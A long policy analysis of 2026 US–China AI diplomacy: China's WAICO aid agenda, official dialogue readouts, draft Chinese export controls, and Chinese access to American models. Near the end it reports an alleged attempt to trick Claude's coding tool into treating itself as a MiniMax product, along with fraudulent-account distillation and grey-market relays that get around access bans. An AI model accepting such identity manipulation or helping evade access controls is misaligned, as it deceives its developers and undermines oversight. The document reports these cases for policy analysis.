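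China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it. A foreign ministry spokesman told 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that WAICO had 38 founding members by then and that China was still working to get it running.

SESEC's membership list from the summer has 16 countries in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any major Western democracy. A council makes decisions and can admit other states as observers, and a secretariat carries the decisions out. The organisation's three priorities are building capacity, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None makes help conditional on safety rules, which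 is a large difference from Atoms for Peace and the AI proposals modelled on it.

China's state planning agency published a plan on 17 July 2026 that likely sets out WAICO's programme. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives in the plan, including wider access to computing power, open-source sharing, training, and joint work on standards and safety. The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

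This agenda is close to what many governments want. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that same month and received more than 1,500 submissions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of first-hand accounts of the Shanghai conference, reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity-building first.

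### What China has delivered

The largest benefit China has provided so far is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies supply them, not the state. By February 2026, Alibaba had released more than 400 models in its Qwen series. Users had downloaded them over a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and had built more than 200,000 other models from them, according to Yao.

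Some of those derived models serve languages that American companies had little reason to cover. A team in Uganda used Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI programme moved its model for Southeast Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Qwen. In September 2025, Laos released a national model trained on Lao texts and developed through a joint centre with China.

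Training is on a much smaller scale. The third workshop in a Chinese capacity-building series, held in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries. Xi has now promised 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. That would be about 27 a year for each of the other 37 WAICO members if only they received places. Huawei has signed an agreement with Peru to train 20,000 young people, four times Xi's figure for the whole developing world, though the courses may be much shorter.

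The best-documented programme combines training with compute. *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (王, 2026) describes a course in Beijing for university lecturers, run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with Peking University and an African Union science body. The first group came from ten African countries in April 2026 and studied chip architecture and how to train a model across many machines, using FlagOS, the academy's software for running AI on different kinds of chips.

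One of them, Kedir Yassin Hussen, went home to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and taught colleagues and students for six days, using computing resources that the programme supplied. It is less clear whether such courses leave lasting capacity. A laboratory at Addis Ababa University gave its students access to its own servers, and demand rose so fast that the laboratory needed staff and procedures to allocate time on them. When asked how much of the computing capacity in Nigeria's AI strategy existed, a Nigerian official gave no figure and pointed to training schemes. Even 王, writing for a Chinese state outlet, left open whether local teams could keep teaching and maintain what they built.

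Chinese AI applications are also in use abroad. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) says that Cambodian shrimp farmers more than tripled their annual income per hectare with feeding drones and water sensors from a programme between China and Southeast Asian countries. South Africa's railway authority uses a Huawei system to detect hazards on the line. In Brazil, China's State Grid uses its AI model to inspect its subsidiary's power lines. Yao counts this among China's international public goods, although State Grid is at least partly looking after its own property.

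| Benefit | Delivered | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 400 open Qwen models (Yao) | An initiative for more open-source sharing (Lexis China) |
| Courses | Workshops of a few dozen people (Yao), lecturers from ten African countries (王) | 5,000 places over five years (Xi) |
| Compute | Computing resources for trained lecturers (王), commercial clouds in Dubai and Cambodia (Yao) | An initiative for wider access to computing power (Lexis China) |
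| Applications | Farming in Cambodia, rail safety in South Africa (Xinhua) | Weather warnings for 30 countries, centres with six regional groupings (Xi) |
| Money | Mostly company investment | A Tencent investment of over $150 million in Saudi Arabia (Yao) |

China's record is weakest on public money. In his speech, Xi promised places, centres and a warning system but named no sum. Tencent's money is a business investment in cloud services and will go to Saudi Arabia, which already has plenty of capital. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute. A Chinese contribution to that fund would be a better sign of generosity than another action plan.

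### A developing country with frontier models

China has long called itself a developing country, and at the UN it works with the main bloc of developing states under the name "Group of 77 and China". In September 2025 Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, where developing countries can claim easier terms, but Chinese officials added that China remained a developing country.

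China's claim to be a developing country is harder to sustain in AI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, calls it "increasingly strained" as China's economic power becomes harder to play down. In his July speech, Xi did not describe China as a developing country but spoke of helping the Global South and answering its call. Yao's report similarly describes an AI divide between North and South, then treats China separately, as a supplier of public goods.

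China does share one grievance with developing countries: American rules limit the chips it can buy. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have capped sales to many developing countries too, and in January 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry responded that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy" (Global Times, *AI is humanity's common asset*, 2025). That response let Beijing defend its own access to chips while speaking for dozens of other governments.

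People in the industry told Graylin at the 2026 conference that China still trains its frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware located abroad. Chinese policy aims to end that dependence. KrASIA reports that in April 2025 Xi told the party leadership to master core technologies such as advanced semiconductors, and called for more help for developing countries at the same session.

How Chinese officials describe their need for chips matters for any offer. Xi's speech urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about export controls. On this view, if Washington let Chinese companies buy chips, it would be ending discrimination, and China would owe it nothing in return. An American negotiator would see the same step as a concession that deserved a safety commitment.

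### China can also withhold technology

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would add 40 entries, with 23 on AI, 12 on solar power and five on biomedicine. China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

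The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Few foreign customers would expect to buy these. But other entries concern models, agents and computing clusters more generally, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

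The draft has large exemptions. It covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, where the model stays on the company's servers. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would give open-source exports simpler licensing. The Ugandan team could therefore keep using Qwen 3, but its access to a future, more capable model might depend on a licence.

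China's commerce ministry called the change routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Officials also cited concern about misuse, Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times gave a more revealing reason: China used to rely on importing technology but now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out.

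Washington gives much the same reasons for its own controls, which Beijing condemns. Graylin and colleagues include among the sceptics' arguments that China may be copying a policy it calls illegitimate. The draft also weakens China's claim to be the more dependable supplier. A developing country that builds its public services on Chinese models must estimate the probability (p) that China will keep supplying them, and the draft lowers p somewhat for future models. The country would keep any models it has already downloaded, which is an advantage over access that an American company can switch off.

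The draft changes the kind of deal an American negotiator might seek with China. A country that controls exports has something to trade, so the two governments could discuss which technologies each will release and which neither should sell to anyone. Such an exchange between suppliers would fit China's view of itself much better than a package of benefits for a country that has fallen behind.

### Markets, votes and influence

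Sceptics think China's generosity is mainly a way to win customers and allies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning China's chips, cloud services and models. Schaefer thinks WAICO is a way to move the Global South onto that stack. SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards by default.

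China has a commercial motive for offering free models. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese AI companies earn little at home from text models and now depend on foreign demand for growth. Free models bring in users, some of whom will later pay for Chinese cloud services. China also benefits diplomatically. Each developing country has one vote in the General Assembly, and the support of 143 states for China's resolution lets it claim to speak for a majority. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the conference who took Xi's message to be that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology".

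Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that project.

All of this is plausible, but American programmes have had similar motives from the start. Atoms for Peace was partly a contest with the Soviet Union for influence in the developing world. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 calls for the United States to export its full AI stack to countries willing to join an American AI alliance.

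A selfish motive also does not make the benefit worthless. The lecturer in Gondar learned the same things whatever Beijing hoped to gain. Schaefer expects WAICO to appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to take rules from institutions they did not help build. But China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations were not very successful, and Schaefer wants a broader range of countries to join before believing that this one is different. Graylin and colleagues conclude that the sceptics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme overlaps so much with the UN's that the two could work together.

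What Washington could offer China depends on China's motives. If China mainly wants poorer countries to get AI, it should welcome American money and chips for that purpose. If it mainly wants those countries to depend on China, an American partner would get in the way.

### Giving together

The test for judging an offer, p(B − A) − D > C, has no term for standing. A package that casts China as a recipient has a cost beyond dependence, because it undermines what Beijing tells its partners in WAICO. A role as joint provider could have the opposite effect. The test can include this as R, the gain or loss in standing, which is added to the left side:

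p(B − A) − D + R > C

In the earlier invented example, the near-peer lost 10 by accepting a benefit, before counting any commitment. If being seen as a recipient has an R of −5, the loss grows to 15. Suppose instead that a joint programme for third countries is worth 20 more to China than running its own programme alone, with p still at 0.5. China would not rely on the programme for its own technology, so D might be only 2, and R might be +5. China would then gain 13, and could accept a commitment that reduced that gain by less than 13.

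The size of R is a guess, but the secrecy around China's 1997 promise on Iran suggests that it exists.

There is also some evidence that the Chinese side is interested in providing AI benefits jointly with the United States. Chinese contacts told Graylin at a conference in Shanghai that they were willing to invest alongside Americans in AI infrastructure for the Global South. They wanted a new brand for it, separate from both China's Belt and Road Initiative and the Marshall Plan, so that neither country would appear to be joining the other's aid programme. These were private remarks and did not commit China to anything. The same contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. That doubt matters less for a joint programme than for a supply of chips to China, because China could carry on with its own programme if Washington pulled out.

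The projects would vary widely in difficulty, with a shared disaster-warning system among the easiest. China has promised its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, to 30 countries, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, named it as a project that could bring results soon. Teacher training and datasets for neglected languages would be similarly uncontroversial. Graylin and colleagues also suggest that Washington could seek observer status at WAICO or connect WAICO's programmes to the proposed UN fund.

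Jointly funding data centres would be much harder, because Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. A shared data centre in Malaysia or Kenya would need rules on who could use its chips, and someone to check that users obeyed them. The United States and China would also have to choose whose chips and models to install, which is what their companies are competing over. Critics in Washington would object that working with WAICO lends respectability to Chinese rules on political content.

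In return, the United States could most naturally ask for promises about what both countries supply to others. The two countries could agree to test models for dangerous capabilities before providing them under the programme, or draw up a common list of systems that neither would export. China accepted supplier rules of this kind in nuclear trade, and its October draft suggests that it already accepts the principle of controlling AI exports. Such rules would be difficult to apply to open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

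A joint programme would give China little reason to limit its own frontier models. China already runs programmes for developing countries without American help, so a partnership would add only a little. The Soviet Union also supplied other countries with civilian nuclear technology while it continued to build nuclear weapons.

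## What have Chinese officials asked for in AI talks with Washington?

The Chinese contacts who liked the idea of investing in AI for poorer countries alongside Americans said so privately, but in official AI talks with Washington, Chinese officials have asked for other things. In 2024 they openly objected to American chip controls. In 2026 they have mostly asked for equal treatment and a role in writing global rules. Public accounts of these talks mention no Chinese request for American models or subsidised computing power, which benefit-sharing offers usually include.

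After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. The Chinese and American versions often differ.

| Meeting | Common ground | Chinese emphasis | American emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI brings both opportunities and risks | Objections to chip controls | Misuse of AI, including by China |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | | |
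| Beijing, May 2026 | The two countries should talk about AI | An agreement to launch an official dialogue | Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | The two countries should not guard against each other | An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI needs human control | More communication about safety risks | Humans must take part in major military decisions |

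### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as a meeting for "setting up the table". The meeting produced no joint statement and no projects. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected strongly to American pressure on its AI industry, including the chip controls. China has not complained about the chip controls as plainly in any later readout of AI talks.

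The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with the ministries that usually handle technical questions in a supporting role. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department and included specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, China valued having the dialogue regardless of what the delegates said.

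The two sides also disagreed about global rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role and rules to be based on "broad consensus", so that a small group of countries could not set them. The United States did not endorse a leading role for the UN and seemed wary of the words "rules" and "standards".

Biden's last meeting as president with Xi was in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, describes the commitment in almost the same words. China made this promise while the chip controls were in force, and the United States made the same promise in return. It required little of either side,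 since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war.

The Geneva dialogue never had a second round. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in it, and the two governments argued mainly about chips and computing power.

### Was there a safety pact in May 2026?

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House had not formally announced this agreement. The official statements describe only an agreement to talk, although some news aggregators later reported that the leaders had signed an AI safety pact. When Fox News asked Trump whether there would be guardrails, he answered, "That could be. We talked about it." He added that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing.

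Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries were "going to set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lim and Kok (2026) confirm in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. The two governments announced in September that they were establishing it.

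The Fudan researchers point out that Bessent's goal focuses on criminals and terrorists, whom both states fear, rather than on what the states themselves do with AI. That makes it easier for China to accept. But a serious effort to keep powerful models from such groups would raise the question of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. The promise made in May could therefore be hard to keep once negotiators work out what it covers.

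### From New York to the White House

Relations over technology worsened during the summer. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

The talks went ahead anyway on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for trade negotiations that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng, who also negotiates tariffs,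 led the Chinese side, whereas the foreign ministry had led it in Geneva.

Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could threaten national security. This channel, the year's most concrete result, therefore seems to have been Washington's idea.

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi called both countries major AI powers that compete but have more reason to cooperate. He said they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also wanted to continue the dialogue, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

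Xi's remark about guarding against each other is probably the closest he came to mentioning export controls in this account, whose passage on AI does not mention chips. The remark lets Beijing object to the whole policy of restricting technology without asking for any particular product.

The two governments then published very similar texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI", even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

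Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries have had trouble with crisis lines before. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

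### What Wang Yi added

After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined the respect China expects from the United States in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). It covers each country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, its choice of social system and development path, and its "core interests and major concerns". Most of this has little to do with AI. When Chinese officials use the word "respect" in AI talks, they are drawing on a list that includes Taiwan, most of which an American official responsible for AI could not grant.

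Wang's request on 23 October was more specific. He told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should guard against risks and also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In 2024 China had wanted the UN to take the lead. Wang's wording is compatible with that, but it gives the two AI powers a special role in preparing the rules.

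This is one of the few official Chinese requests that an AI agreement could meet directly. It also conflicts with what Washington has said it wants. In a May interview reported by Reuters, Bessent said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI and then spread them to the world. Trump opposes global regulation more generally. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he warned at the Shenzhen summit in November that regulation could hamper innovation.

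### Shenzhen and the November round

In early November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Bessent also expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

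Testing before release would require more of China than anything the two sides had agreed so far. Beijing has been silent about it and might still agree, but Bessent's agenda does not commit China to it.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was not the separate dialogue they had promised. Neither the Chinese readout of their meeting nor the report of Bessent's television interview the next day mentions a session of that dialogue.

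In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for stronger communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout does not mention chips, although three days earlier Washington had tightened its chip rules and moved to restrict China's use of foreign data centres. But it says the two countries should "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could include chips.

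According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout contains only the general phrase about human control, so the military agreement remains an American claim until a Chinese text confirms it. Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have turned a broad principle into a military promise.

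### Why did chips disappear from the summit in May?

It isn't certain whether chip export controls came up at the summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) quotes Greer telling Bloomberg that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls". The Fudan researchers quote a weaker remark he made to Bloomberg, that the controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first told reporters that the subject "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". The leaders may have discussed it briefly, but either way chips were a much smaller topic than they had been in Geneva.

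One explanation, from Trivium, is that Beijing now cares less about American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also cites "reduced urgency" as a factor. China had itself been restricting imports of American chips, and foreign controls help its self-reliance policy by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025.

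That figure also means more than half the chips were still foreign. Foreign chips are generally more powerful, so the Chinese share of total computing power was probably below 41 percent. Black-market prices suggest that Chinese developers still wanted better chips than domestic suppliers could offer. Beijing's goals for its chip industry differ from what an AI laboratory wants this year, and the government may have been willing to let laboratories wait.

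China also had less reason to press for chips during the summit. Reuters reported at the time that Washington had approved purchases of H200s, a second-tier Nvidia chip, by about ten Chinese companies, but China was hesitating to buy them.

Another explanation is that China now raises chips in its trade negotiations. These were regular by 2026, and the New York talks were the eighth round. On a call with Bessent in July, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to TTNews (2026). The published account does not specify the measures, so it is unclear whether they included chip controls. But the call shows that Beijing used the trade channel for complaints it did not make to Trump in public.

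AI and trade talks are less separate than they look, because the AI dialogue now falls under the trade mechanism, with He Lifeng and Bessent leading both. Chips and AI safety may be separate agenda items, but the same people negotiate them. That would make a deal linking the two easier to arrange than it was in 2024, if either government wanted one.

Finally, China may have kept quiet as a tactic. Asking for chips would show Washington how much China needs them and invite it to demand something in return. It would also fit badly with the official message that China can manage alone. Trivium suggests a related motive, that Beijing is buying time for domestic companies. On this view, Chinese officials can tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly make them much tighter.

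Tactical silence is the hardest of the three explanations to test, since a government would say nothing whether it had stopped caring or was hiding its interest. The low-priority reading fits best with China's conduct in May, when it was discouraging purchases that Washington had allowed. The trade channel helps explain where the remaining complaints went. But both explanations apply to a period when the American rules were loosening slightly. Washington tightened them in November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip restrictions among the main open disputes. If Beijing was patient only because there had been no sudden escalation, its silence in May is weak evidence of what it would ask for in 2027.

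At least in public, Beijing has not made relief from chip controls a condition for talking about AI safety. China agreed to the incident channel less than three weeks after the accusations about distillation, and Xi called for more AI coordination three days after the new chip limits.

### What scholars and unofficial dialogues add

Chinese scholars can be more specific than officials, but they do not speak for the government. The Fudan researchers think China is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but they do not expect it to accept "conditional approval" of chip purchases in place of fair market access. The January 2026 American rules for such sales require that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips be tested on American soil. The researchers think accepting those terms could look like recognising Washington's authority over the rules of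 the supply chain. The objection is partly about standing, the R in the earlier test, so China might turn down a chip it wanted because of the terms of sale.

They also call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. No Chinese official says this in the 2026 readouts, so it is better understood as advice or expectation than as a demand.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees the incident channel as useful because it does not require the two countries to trust each other first. Sun wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way to classify incidents, so that each side can quickly find out what happened and whether anyone intended it. The September texts include none of these details. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told the same reporters that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking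 as the main problem, by which Chen means the American wish to widen the gap between the two countries. Supplying China with older chips, in any quantity, would not remove that complaint.

The most detailed list of wishes comes from a meeting in Beijing in October 2025, where former officials, academics and industry experts from both countries discussed the digital economy. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track II. National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) sets out the recommendations that both delegations endorsed:

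- The two countries would set up a joint technical body to clarify which security concerns decide an export licence.
- That body would also establish a process for removing companies and technologies from control lists.
- Governments would assess chips by their use and permit those with no national security implications. A similar system would cover the rare earths that China restricts.
- The United States would consider easing visas for Chinese chip and AI scholars attending conferences.
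- The two governments would begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work in both countries.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts would hold a separate high-level dialogue on how humans might lose control of AI, protected from the ups and downs of the relationship.
- Neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

Both delegations agreed to all of this, so the document does not show which side asked for what. The easier visas and the route off the control lists would mainly benefit China, and the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose industry those lists affect. But even this request is modest, because the participants wanted a way for companies to get off the lists and did not call for abolishing them. They also expected American restrictions on the most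 advanced chips to continue.

The document attributes one argument to the Chinese participants, that China's controls on rare earths were a response to American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. This suggests that they saw relief from chip controls as something to exchange for relief from rare earth controls. An American negotiator who asked for an AI safety commitment instead would have to explain why China should make one when it could offer to ease its rare earth controls.

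The participants also found that the two countries mean different things by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Americans in the field use "AI security" mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two governments could therefore agree to cooperate on *anquan* and still expect different work from each other.

Commentators outside government often call for predictable rules. After the Washington summit, a commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), expressed hope that the dialogue would help create a "stable, transparent and predictable" environment for research and industry. It criticised barriers to technology and trade but did not mention chips. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable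 and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Published licence criteria and a route off the control lists would be unusual benefits, because Washington could offer them without sending China more chips. They would raise p, the test's term for the chance that a supply lasts, by making it harder for an official to cut off a company without giving a reason. But they would not raise it much unless the criteria were stable. The September summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened the chip rules again about a week after the extension began.

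## Would access to American AI models appeal to China?

Beijing is not known to have asked for American models in official talks, but Chinese companies and programmers use them, often through resellers that the American developers are trying to shut out. This demand gives Washington limited bargaining power, because the Chinese government itself restricts foreign models and the kinds of access Washington would consider safe are the ones China needs least. Models that find security flaws in software are the main exception.

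### Who bans what

Anthropic has the strictest rules of the large American developers. It already barred users in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned by companies based there, wherever that organisation operates. The company argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that the firms could use its models to train competing ones.

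OpenAI does not offer its models in China either, but it serves Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can check that they follow its rules. Google sells in Hong Kong and Singapore. Both companies told the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). Some of China's largest technology companies therefore already had a form of the access that a deal would offer, and Beijing had promised nothing in return.

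China also restricts access to American AI models. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the government's limits on political content, and many must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. Tech Edition describes one case in which the regulator's Chongqing branch summoned a studio that was offering ChatGPT and ordered it to disable access immediately.

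The 2023 rules do not apply to a company that uses a model only for its own work, so they restrict programmers' access less than consumers'. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers about "relay services", which pass users' requests to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry was worried about leaked data and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. Jiang mentions no order to stop using American models.

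An American offer to open ChatGPT to the Chinese public would require Beijing to relax its censorship or OpenAI to apply it. Access for businesses and researchers would be easier to arrange, and the demand comes from them.

### The grey market

Chinese developers want American models mainly for writing software, and Jiang reports that the American models are still stronger at it. Large companies use them too. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance accessed Anthropic's Claude models through overseas entities and cloud services.

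Smaller customers buy from resellers. Six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district sold access to American models, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found such services operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. The size of the trade is uncertain. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives both the figure in the title and a much lower one of just over 10,800 servers.

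In China, access to Claude can cost as little as a tenth of the normal price, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Banned Nvidia servers sell there for five or six times the American price. The difference is mostly due to supply. A reseller can share one subscription among many customers or open accounts with stolen identities, but each server has to be smuggled in. The low price of access shows that the bans have not made it scarce, but does not prove that buyers care little about American models. A legal offer at the full price would cost some Chinese programmers ten times what they pay now.

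Legal access would be more dependable than illegal access. Relay operators can leak or sell what passes through their servers, and the American developers keep closing accounts. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes a Beijing start-up founder who suddenly lost access to Claude's programming tool in the week after Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID. A business in that position would probably pay something for a contract. If Anthropic's identity checks work, illegal access will get worse and legal access will be worth more.

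TechRadar reports that American companies, meanwhile, are adopting DeepSeek's models because they cost a fraction of the price of comparable ones and carry no licence fee. A Chinese company that loses access to Claude can use the same models. It would lose some quality, particularly on long programming tasks, where the gap of several months described earlier matters most. That would inconvenience the company, but its government would hardly make a safety commitment to prevent it. Beijing may even see an advantage in the American bans, which RTÉ credits with spurring the growth of Chinese models.

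### Distillation

Chinese AI laboratories can also use American models for distillation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers picks up some of that model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The advisory behind the American government's September accusation, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude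 Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also wrote that MiniMax had used Claude's programming tool for its own software work while trying to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The advisory should be read with some care. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 could have learned from them, but the original R1, released in January 2025, could not. It is also hard to tell from a count of exchanges how much of a model's ability came from those exchanges. Still, Anthropic and the agencies make the same basic accusation, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had cut off users linked to Alibaba on the same suspicion.

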